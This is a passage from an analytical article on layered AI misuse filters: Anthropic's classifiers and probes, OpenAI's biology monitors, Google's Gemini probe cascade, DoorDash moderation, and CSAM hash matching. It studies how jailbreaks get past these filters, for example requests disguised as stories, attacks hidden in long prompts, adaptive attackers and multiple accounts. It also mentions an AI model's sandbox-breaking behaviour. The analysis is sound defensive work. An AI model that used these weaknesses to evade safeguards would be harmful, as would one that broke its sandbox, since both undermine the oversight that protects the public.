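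To find out why, they used Spearman correlation to compare how the detectors ranked the recorded attacks from least to most harmful. The correlation is 1 if two detectors put the attacks in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The Haiku classifier's ranking was less similar to the probe's than to the small separate classifier's.

This is direct evidence for layer diversity. The probe learned from about a quarter of the same examples as the classifiers, and its labels were the scores of another Constitutional Classifier. The studies of language models as judges found that models from different companies often share errors. Here the detectors came from one company and had similar training data, yet two that worked differently complemented each other better than two of the same kind. How a detector works and what it reads may therefore matter more than who built it.

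But the probe was also a better detector than the small classifier, so it might have been a better partner for the Haiku classifier even if its misses had overlapped with the Haiku classifier's as much as the small classifier's did. A cleaner test would pair the Haiku classifier with a second separate classifier as accurate as the probe.

Spearman correlation also covers every recorded attack, including the many that all the detectors caught easily. Two detectors could rank those easy attacks differently and still miss the same few others. The drop in misses for the mixed pair is better evidence than the correlation that its detectors miss different attacks.

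The choice of attacks may also have favoured the probe. The bounty programmes before the final one tested filters made of separate classifiers. If the recorded attacks came from those programmes, people had written them to get past that kind of detector, and a probe would look unusually good at catching what the classifiers missed. That advantage could shrink once attackers targeted the probe too. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers, but the tests of the probe alone can't confirm this because they used only old attacks.

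The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which tends to make results look better than they are. This is probably a minor problem for the mixed pair, since they report that equal weights work almost as well.

The final system uses the probe twice. It first screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then decides on those by combining the two scores:

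$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This is a score ensemble, so one detector's score can outweigh the other's. If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, a probability of about 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the filter would let the exchange through. The differences between the two detectors also help only with exchanges that the probe escalates.

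In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The classifier therefore used about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is consistent with the eightfold saving the researchers report.

### Four campaigns and 21 vulnerabilities

The table compares the four designs. Costs are relative to the two-classifier system, and refusals are the share of queries in real traffic that each design refused.

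| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand | Relative cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

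The savings are large and fairly easy to verify, but the robustness figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes every other rate in the table. If the final system were only as robust as the cascade, testers would still have found one vulnerability or none about half the time.

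The difference is clearer when the last three designs are pooled. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original pair, and chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about one time in 20. All three read the prompt and answer together, so this supports the exchange classifier. The pooled figures can't show which of the three is best, and the evidence that the mixed pair is more robust than a single classifier comes almost entirely from the recorded attacks.

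Even these calculations count every query as a separate attempt, although a tester may send thousands of small variations on one idea. The researchers also counted only queries from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude those who were using the free access for something else. As a result, the filter under test partly determined how many queries were counted.

The campaigns differed in other ways. From the cascade onwards, testers no longer spent credits on queries, so they could try more variations per idea, which would lower the rate even if the filter were no better. They also received sample questions and grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. The maximum payment rose to $35,000, while attacks that worked on fewer questions earned less than before. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions. Some of these changes would raise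 the rate and others would lower it, so their net effect is unknown.

The protected model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the first change mattered little, because the earlier paper found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. But the classifiers also changed, from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, between the second and third designs, so the table compares model generations as well as detector arrangements.

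The final system refused about 40% more queries than the cascade did, so some of its apparent robustness could come from being stricter. In its summary, Anthropic highlights an 87% drop in refusals, calculated by comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase reported for the first version in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% for the two-classifier system in the table, the drop is about 32%.

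Anthropic designed these filters, ran the bounty programmes and graded the attacks with its own methods. The UK and US government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the paper credits them without reporting their results separately. When Anthropic proposed its own scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is in 2026, it noted that no agreed framework exists, so an outsider would find it hard to compare Anthropic's results with another company's.

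### Filters on current Claude models

Anthropic now runs classifiers on every request to its most capable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

Anthropic doesn't say how closely these filters follow the 2026 design. A conference abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the cascade as the production system and says the researchers also explored probes, but the full paper calls the version with the probe production-grade. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the current biology classifiers as smaller AI systems trained from a constitution, and doesn't mention probes. If Anthropic uses probes, it needs a new one for each model.

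The most visible change is the fallback Anthropic introduced when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request on certain topics, a less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The table shows which model takes over, based on the Fable help page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model in use | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier AI models |
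|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |

Dual-use biology is work, such as virology or toxicology, that could serve either medicine or weapons. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks, but it still has safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. On Opus 5 and 5.5, another classifier blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and those requests don't fall back to another model. Software that uses Claude through Anthropic's API has a fallback only if its developer sets one up.

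With fallback, a false alarm does less harm because the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. The operator can therefore set a lower threshold than for a filter that only refuses, as Anthropic did at launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company later explained that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries.

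The fallback model's own safeguards can refuse the request again, but the model improves safety mainly because it has less knowledge of how to do harm.

In July, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a jailbreak that had led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported the company's claim that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Adding a layer for a known weakness is close to what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity. However, the 99% figure applies only to that technique, and an adaptive attacker would try another.

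In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, without adding a layer. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no miss rate for either version, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from better judgment and how much from a more lenient policy.

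Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is the version for general use, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos.

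### Checks after the conversation

Some of Anthropic's detectors look for misuse but don't block anything. A 2025 safeguards report already described Anthropic using more powerful classifiers to search for jailbreaks offline. These can be slower and use more compute than a real-time filter, because nobody is waiting for an answer.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used Claude to assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is and how urgently a person should look at it. The user doesn't see this exchange. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

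On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another detector, so they wouldn't reflect any harm that both missed. The false positive rate is about 20 times the refusal rate of the production system tested on Sonnet 4.5. That would be a serious problem for a filter that blocks requests, but it is more acceptable when sorting conversations for review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment doesn't block requests, and Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards for that.

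Zhang and colleagues say that Claude's assessment of its own conversations has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. The assessment comes after the response, with a new instruction and the whole conversation in view, so Claude may notice something it ignored while answering, though they don't say how often this happens. Self-assessment still seems less independent than a separate detector. If a jailbreak gets Claude to treat a harmful request as harmless, Claude may well repeat the mistake in its assessment, and Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

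Offline checks can also help when the real-time filter isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

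## Cheap screening before expensive checking at OpenAI, Google and DoorDash

In Anthropic's final design, the probe screens every exchange and also helps to judge the suspicious ones. In a stricter cascade, only the expensive detector can block anything, so the cheap one saves money without adding protection. If the cheap detector can also block items by itself, it can add protection too. OpenAI, Google and DoorDash have described cascades that differ in whether the cheap detector can do this.

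### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a filter for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definite evidence that this model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it added safeguards as if the model could.

A fast topical classifier first decides whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before giving its verdict, decides where the response falls in a list of biological threats. The list has three main categories:

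- Weaponization covers help with almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
- High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with modifying, growing or deploying an agent that can reproduce itself. A vaccine developer might need the same help.
- Low-risk dual-use biology covers general scientific explanations.

The filter runs on all of the agent's traffic and checks user messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

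The topical classifier reduces how much content the reasoning monitor has to check, and the monitor alone assesses whether that content is dangerous. If the topical classifier could block content by itself, it would block harmless material such as biology homework.

OpenAI published accuracy figures for both. Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector was right to flag.

| Detector | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
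|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology, among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk help, among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product rule for cascades gives a combined recall of 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, so the filter would miss roughly one harmful response in five.

Whether the two layers fail independently matters less here than usual. If both recalls applied to the same harmful items, the combined recall would be between 79.8% and 83.8%, however the misses overlapped. The range is narrow because the topical classifier misses few harmful items.

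But OpenAI measured the two recalls on different data. It tested the topical classifier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, in which most of the biology was presumably harmless. A harmful request might be easier to recognise as biology than a typical biology question, or much harder if someone has disguised it. If a jailbreak disguised virology questions as stories about baking, and the topical classifier recognised only half of them as biology, the filter could catch at most half, no matter how good the reasoning monitor was.

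The reasoning monitor's test was deliberately difficult, with jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk help. Its recall on ordinary harmful requests is therefore probably above 83.8%. The 80% estimate works best as a rough figure for hard cases in which the subject is obvious. It also assumes one check per request, but the filter checks each turn of a conversation at several points, so it may catch a request it missed at first.

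### What the monitor adds to the model's refusals

OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, so the model and the cascade together form a veto stack. On difficult prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. If the cascade missed 20% of the unsafe answers, users would receive an unsafe answer to about 2.4% of the prompts.

This figure depends heavily on whether the cascade and the model fail independently. It could be as high as 12.1% if the cascade tended to miss the same prompts that fooled the model, and it would be zero if the cascade caught all of them.

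GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used the same two detectors. OpenAI reprinted the accuracy figures without retesting them, but published some evidence on how often the monitor catches what gets past the model. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, people made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and submitted 277 high-quality reports of success. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were not violations.

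This is encouraging because it tests the monitor on the answers it is needed for. However, even if the 58 successes were independent, the miss rate could still be about 5%, and they came from only six kinds of attack. It's also unclear how much the participants had to contend with this monitor while writing their prompts.

Testers who set out to defeat every layer had more success. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The institute had information that an ordinary attacker wouldn't, including the monitor's private reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI says it patched all seven. FAR.AI spent 80 hours testing GPT-5 and found one possible way past the whole system, but using it made the model's answers substantially worse.

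### The design in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI later extended the safeguards from biology to hacking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose one with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation probes, which it calls activation classifiers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a filter that still has two tiers, but the first tier now uses two kinds of topical classifier. One reads the model's activations, and the other is an updated version of the classifiers from earlier releases. If either flags a message, a specially trained reasoning model checks it against the list of threats and can block the response.

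A second topical classifier could catch harmful items that the first one clears. If each had a recall of 96% and they missed items independently, together they would miss 0.16%. But on the 2025 figures, even perfect topic detection would raise the whole filter's recall only from 80.4% to 83.8%. Raising the reasoning monitor's recall to 95% instead would bring the total to 91.2%.

The activation classifiers are therefore likely to help most with disguised requests, where the older classifiers' recall could be well below 96%. A model must work out what a disguised question is about before it can answer usefully, so its activations may reveal a subject that the wording hides.

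For higher-risk uses, the system also stops sending text to the user when activation classifiers detect that the model may be about to produce something harmful. A separate check then decides whether the content really is harmful, and the system either blocks the answer or resumes it. A false alarm from the activation classifier only makes a harmless user wait briefly, so OpenAI can set its threshold low.

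OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is an unusually direct acknowledgement of the problem Knight and Leveson found, but training the layers separately doesn't remove it. In 2025, OpenAI used the same list of biological threats to train its model's refusals and to build the monitor. If a dangerous technique was missing from the list, neither layer would have been trained to stop it.

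For Astra, OpenAI tested the two tiers together on examples checked by experts, including borderline cases from real traffic and conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch. Because the tiers were tested together, there was no need to multiply figures from different datasets.

In outside testing, the nonprofit SecureBio found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so some of the improvement probably comes from Astra being stricter overall.

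The model itself also became much harder to jailbreak. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI chose prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so Sol's score is a poor guide to ordinary use. But other safeguards had to stop nearly all of these attacks on Sol, compared with only about one in 37 on Astra.

### Why OpenAI also watches accounts

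OpenAI argues that a filter that misses one hard case in five can still be adequate for biological weapons, because an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months and would have to get past the filter each time. If each of ten harmful requests had an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance of all ten getting through would be about one in ten million.

An attacker with a working jailbreak has better odds than that. If the jailbreak gets through 90% of the time, ten requests in a row will all succeed about 35% of the time. But the attacker has to find the jailbreak first, and the failed attempts leave a record.

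OpenAI uses that record to act against accounts. For ChatGPT agent, automated systems and human reviewers looked for people trying to create a biological threat and banned them. To test the process, OpenAI fed it two days of traffic from its own red-teamers. Every active tester was queued for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. This was probably an easy test, because red-teamers send far more harmful requests than a cautious attacker would. OpenAI also lists using several accounts as a way to avoid detection.

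The problem is harder when a developer builds an app on OpenAI's models, because requests from all the app's users can arrive through one account. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an optional identifier that developers can attach to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can ban one person without cutting off the whole app.

By the time of Astra, OpenAI had options besides banning a user. It can add monitoring, restrict access to biology or hacking help, or ask the user to apply to a programme for verified researchers. For accounts it considers high-risk, it can also make the model refuse a wider range of requests, and it gives the monitors more context.

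An account's history can show things that no single message does, such as a harmful project split into requests that each seem acceptable. But OpenAI mostly reviews accounts that its monitors have already flagged. A jailbreak that worked on the first attempt and fooled every monitor would leave little for a reviewer to find.

### Google's probe and the cases it can't decide

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade of two detectors for prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The first detector, a probe on the model's activations, takes little compute and can block prompts by itself. The second, a language model with instructions on what to look for, takes more compute.

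The probe gives each prompt $x$ a score $s(x)$, and the cascade compares the score with two thresholds:

$$
\text{verdict}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<s(x)<\tau_2\\ \text{block} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau_2\end{cases}
$$

The language model therefore receives only the prompts that the probe can't classify confidently. The product rule doesn't apply, because a prompt can be blocked without both detectors flagging it.

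A cascade of this kind can beat both of its detectors. Suppose the probe and the language model each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts when working alone:

| Probe's score | Harmful prompts | Probe alone misses | Language model alone misses | Cascade misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 850 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Clearly harmless | 50 | 50 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

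The cascade does better than the probe alone because the language model is more accurate on the uncertain prompts, and better than the language model alone because the probe is more accurate overall on the prompts to which it gives confident scores. The advantage over the language model depends on layer diversity. If the language model had missed none of the 850 prompts that the probe scored as clearly harmful, it would have missed only 35 in total, and running it on every prompt would have been safer than using the cascade.

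### How Google tested the detectors

Kramár and colleagues used different prompts for training, choosing thresholds and the final test. The test prompts also differed in kind from the others. For instance, ordinary prompts in the training data came from one Google product and those in the test came from another.

Security experts wrote or selected short attack prompts, as well as harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into Equifax in 2017. The team made the long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. Other attacks developed over several turns of conversation or used known jailbreaks. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid a harmful request inside a story, and another automated check confirmed that the answer was harmful.

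The table compares a probe that averages its scores over all tokens, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight more heavily, the probe the team selected for its cascade, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge. Lower values are better throughout.

| Test set | Simple probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
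| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised in a story | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long, ordinary | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe and Flash depend on the same underlying model but have different weaknesses. The probe misses fewer known jailbreaks, and Flash misses fewer multi-turn and disguised attacks. As with Anthropic's mixed pair, classifiers that read activations seem to make different mistakes from those that read text.

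Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, against 2.64% for the selected probe, but the probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. The weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a miss, because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

The simple probe missed 99% of long attacks because it averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt contain an attack and score 10 each, and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999. A prompt with no attack would average −1, which is almost the same.

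Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each position independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger at least one about 59% of the time. One probe that relied on maximum scores caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The selected probe is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of those averages:

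$$
s(x)=\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}
$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the probe gives it. The actual probe has ten such sets of scores and weights. A single odd token usually can't raise the average much, but a short attack can, no matter how much harmless code surrounds it.

This design works on long prompts even though the team trained it only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error of 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory.

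### What the Google cascade achieved

In Kramár and colleagues' main example, the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone. They also found a setting where the cascade beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, as expected if the probe is better at judging some of them.

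They describe the result as a lower miss rate with the language model running less than 10% of the time. But the graph they cite shows the weighted error, so some of the improvement could come from fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses. They warn that most of the differences in the graph are within the margin of error. They also drew the curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the result look better than it is, though they think the effect is small because there were so few settings to choose from.

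The study is therefore promising but weak evidence that the second stage adds protection. It is much stronger evidence that the cascade saves money, because even a cascade that only matched Flash would be far cheaper.

The cascade can also miss attacks that the language model might catch, because it doesn't pass on inputs that the probe scores as clearly harmless. At its usual threshold, the selected probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks, compared with 21% for Flash, and the cascade can recover only the misses with uncertain scores. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

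Google has deployed probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They present the cascade as an experimental result and don't say that it has been deployed. The study also covered only prompts, so it doesn't show how well such a cascade would judge answers.

### DoorDash's chat filter

People who use DoorDash, a delivery company, can send each other abusive messages. *SafeChat*, a conference talk (Pereira, 2026), describes how the company replaced a moderation system that relied entirely on language models. The new system uses fast internal models for the obvious cases and a language model to score the less obvious ones on several scales. Staff can change the rules without writing code and test a new rule on past messages before using it.

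DoorDash says the system handles millions of messages a day, costs less than sending everything to a language model, responds faster and has reduced safety incidents. The talk's published summary gives no percentages for the savings or the fall in incidents.

The savings are plausible. If the fast models handled 90% of two million daily messages, for example, the language model would score only 200,000. Most people would also get their messages sooner, because obvious cases wouldn't wait for the language model.

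The drop in incidents is harder to interpret. If the fast models only clear harmless messages, the cascade can't catch more than the same language model would if it read every message. Any improvement would have to come from something else, such as better scoring, new rules or a filter quick enough to stop a message before someone reads it. If the fast models can also block obvious abuse, they could catch some messages that the language model would have missed, as in Google's experiment. A count of incidents can't show which explanation is right, since it also depends on how many people report abuse and how many orders the company handles.

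### Different questions, sizes and information

The three cascades differ in what the cheap and costly detectors do.

| | OpenAI | Google | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the cheap detector | Is this about biology or hacking? | Is this a request for a cyberattack? | Is this an obvious case? |
| Question for the costly detector | Which kind of threat is it, if any? | The same | How does it score on several scales? |
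| Cheap detector | Fast classifiers | Probe | Fast internal models |
| Costly detector | Reasoning model | General language model | Language model |
| What the cheap detector reads | Text, and since GPT-5.6 also activations | Activations | Messages |
| Can the cheap detector block by itself? | No | Yes | Not clear |

The detector that uses more compute is a larger model in every case, which explains the savings from screening first but doesn't guarantee that the two detectors will catch different things. OpenAI's detectors can't correct each other's mistakes about harm because they do different jobs. The topical classifier identifies virology requests without assessing whether they are dangerous, and the reasoning monitor never receives the requests that the classifier has cleared. Google's detectors make the same judgment from different information, so each may be right where the other is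 wrong.

In all three systems, the hardest mistakes to find are harmful items that the cheap detector clears. Suppose 100 of every million messages are harmful and the cheap detector clears 4 of them. If staff rechecked 10,000 of the cleared messages at random, they would most likely find no harmful ones. They could recheck messages that scored just below the threshold, but they would miss attacks that scored far below it. To find such attacks, an operator has to test the cascade with new attacks or run a stronger detector over far more of the cleared traffic, which uses up some of the money the cascade was meant to save.

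## Hash matching and classifiers for child sexual abuse images

Every detector in the cascades at OpenAI, Google and DoorDash is a trained model. Companies that look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) combine a trained classifier with a much simpler tool, a list of fingerprints of images that people have already identified as abuse. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, calls the two approaches complementary. Fingerprints find copies of known images, and classifiers estimate whether a previously unseen image shows abuse.

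### How an image becomes a fingerprint

An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is a widely used example. Another is PDQ, which Facebook developed and made public in 2019, according to Lib.rs' *PDQ Hash*.

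PDQ turns the image grey and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then describes the result as a mixture of patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and keeps the strengths of 256 of the coarser ones. Each strength becomes one bit, 1 if it is above the median and 0 otherwise. Compression mostly affects fine detail, so it leaves most of the bits unchanged.

To compare two hashes $a$ and $b$, the software counts the positions at which their bits differ, a number known as the Hamming distance:

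$$d(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}|a_i-b_i|$$

The table shows the calculation on made-up hashes of 16 bits.

| Image | Hash | Distance from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Image on the list | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| Unrelated image | 0010 1011 0111 1100 | 8 |

According to the notes for a PDQ software package on pkg.go.dev, the designers advise treating two hashes as a match if their distance is 31 or less. That is 12% of the 256 bits. On the 16-bit hashes, the limit would be a distance of 1, so the compressed copy matches but the unrelated image doesn't. The designers also recommend discarding hashes with a quality score of 49 or less, because an image with very little detail doesn't give a reliable hash.

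If unrelated images produced random hashes, two hashes would differ in 128 bits on average, and the chance of them differing in 31 or fewer would be about one in $10^{37}$. Even against a list of ten million hashes, an accidental match would practically never happen. Real photographs have some structure in common, so the true rate must be higher, but it's hard to say by how much. McKeown (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested PDQ and several other hashes on a million images, partly because he had found little public evaluation of them.

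Besides accidental matches, mistakes in the list can also cause errors. Each entry records a person's earlier decision that an image shows abuse. If that decision was wrong, the software will match every copy of a harmless image. The accuracy of hash matching therefore depends on the people who check the list as well as on the hash.

### Known images and new ones

A hash list contains only images that someone has already found, so hash matching misses essentially all new material, however well the hash works. Raising the permitted distance between hashes wouldn't fix this, because it would match more unrelated images long before it found new abuse images.

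A classifier learns what abuse images tend to look like, so it can flag one that wasn't in its training data. For the same reason, it can flag a harmless image with similar features, such as a family photograph of a child in the bath. It may also miss a known image that a hash list would have caught, because it doesn't check images against a list.

A service that runs both hash matching and a classifier, and acts on a flag from either, has a veto stack. Suppose that 70% of the abuse images uploaded to the service are already on the hash list, and that hash matching misses 1% of those and all of the rest. It then misses 30.7% overall. If the classifier misses 15% of known and new images alike, it would miss 15% on its own, but only about 4.6% of the images get past both layers. This is the rate expected if the two layers fail independently.

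But the classifier's training images come from past cases, so it might do better on known images than on new ones. If it missed 10% of the known images and 30% of the new ones, its average miss rate would be 16%, barely worse than before. Yet about 9.1% of the images would get past both layers, compared with 4.9% if the layers failed independently. Hash matching can catch known images that the classifier misses, but it can't catch new ones. The classifier is therefore the only layer for new images, and an operator who wants a second has to add another classifier.

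New images matter more as image generators make them easier to produce. TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases child safety blueprint to fight AI enabled abuse* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, recorded over 8,000 cases of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, 14% more than a year earlier. ROOST warns that hotline figures measure detection and reporting, not the amount of abuse, so a rise could come from better tools.

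Hash matching can find copies of an AI-generated image once the image has been identified and added to a hash list. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, says that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hotline, offers separate hash lists for known abuse images and for AI-generated ones. A classifier can help extend the list by flagging new images for a person to confirm. Operators who use the updated list can then detect later copies, but if the person confirmed an image by mistake, they can wrongly flag its copies too.

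### From a flag to a report

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes the company's use of both layers. OpenAI matched uploads against hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools, and ran Thorn's classifier on them to look for new material. Thorn also sells the combination to other companies, including ones that want to check their image generators' output.

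After an image is flagged, a service needs a review queue, trained reviewers, a record of each decision, a way for users to appeal, and a connection to NCMEC, as ROOST's free review software, Coop, shows. OpenAI's guide tells developers to include details such as IP addresses and device identifiers in a report, so that NCMEC can send it to the right police force and the police can identify the suspect. OpenAI says it reports every instance of CSAM it finds, including attempts to request it, and immediately bans the account. If there are signs of ongoing abuse, its staff investigate further and send NCMEC a second report.

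Human review forms a cascade with the automated layers. Either layer can queue an image for review, and a person then decides whether the operator should report it. Reviewers can reduce false reports, but they can also reject real abuse by mistake, and they can't recover an image that neither layer flagged.

The two thresholds in front of the reviewer work differently.

| | Hash matching | Classifier |
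|---|---|---|
| What the number means | Distance from a known image | Estimated likelihood of abuse |
| When the layer flags an image | The distance is low enough | The score is high enough |
| How an operator sets the threshold | Usually from the hash designers' advice | From its own traffic and the number of images its staff can review |
| Most likely false alarm | A harmless image that someone put on the list | A harmless image that looks like abuse |

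A person has already judged the image behind a hash match, so the reviewer mainly has to check that the match and the list are right. A classifier gives only an estimate, so Google's Content Safety API, which other companies can use, returns a priority for review that is higher for images more likely to be CSAM. A service whose staff can check 500 images a day might review the highest-priority images first and set its threshold at the 500th. If uploads doubled and it hired nobody, it would have to raise the threshold and miss more CSAM.

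For services with greater risks, such as image generators and file storage, OpenAI's guide recommends human review of high-confidence or high-severity signals. A severe case can then reach a reviewer even if its score is middling. A false alarm, such as a bath photograph, also does less harm when a person reviews it than when it leads straight to a report. The guide also recommends limiting how much of this material reviewers see, since looking at it can harm them.

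### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

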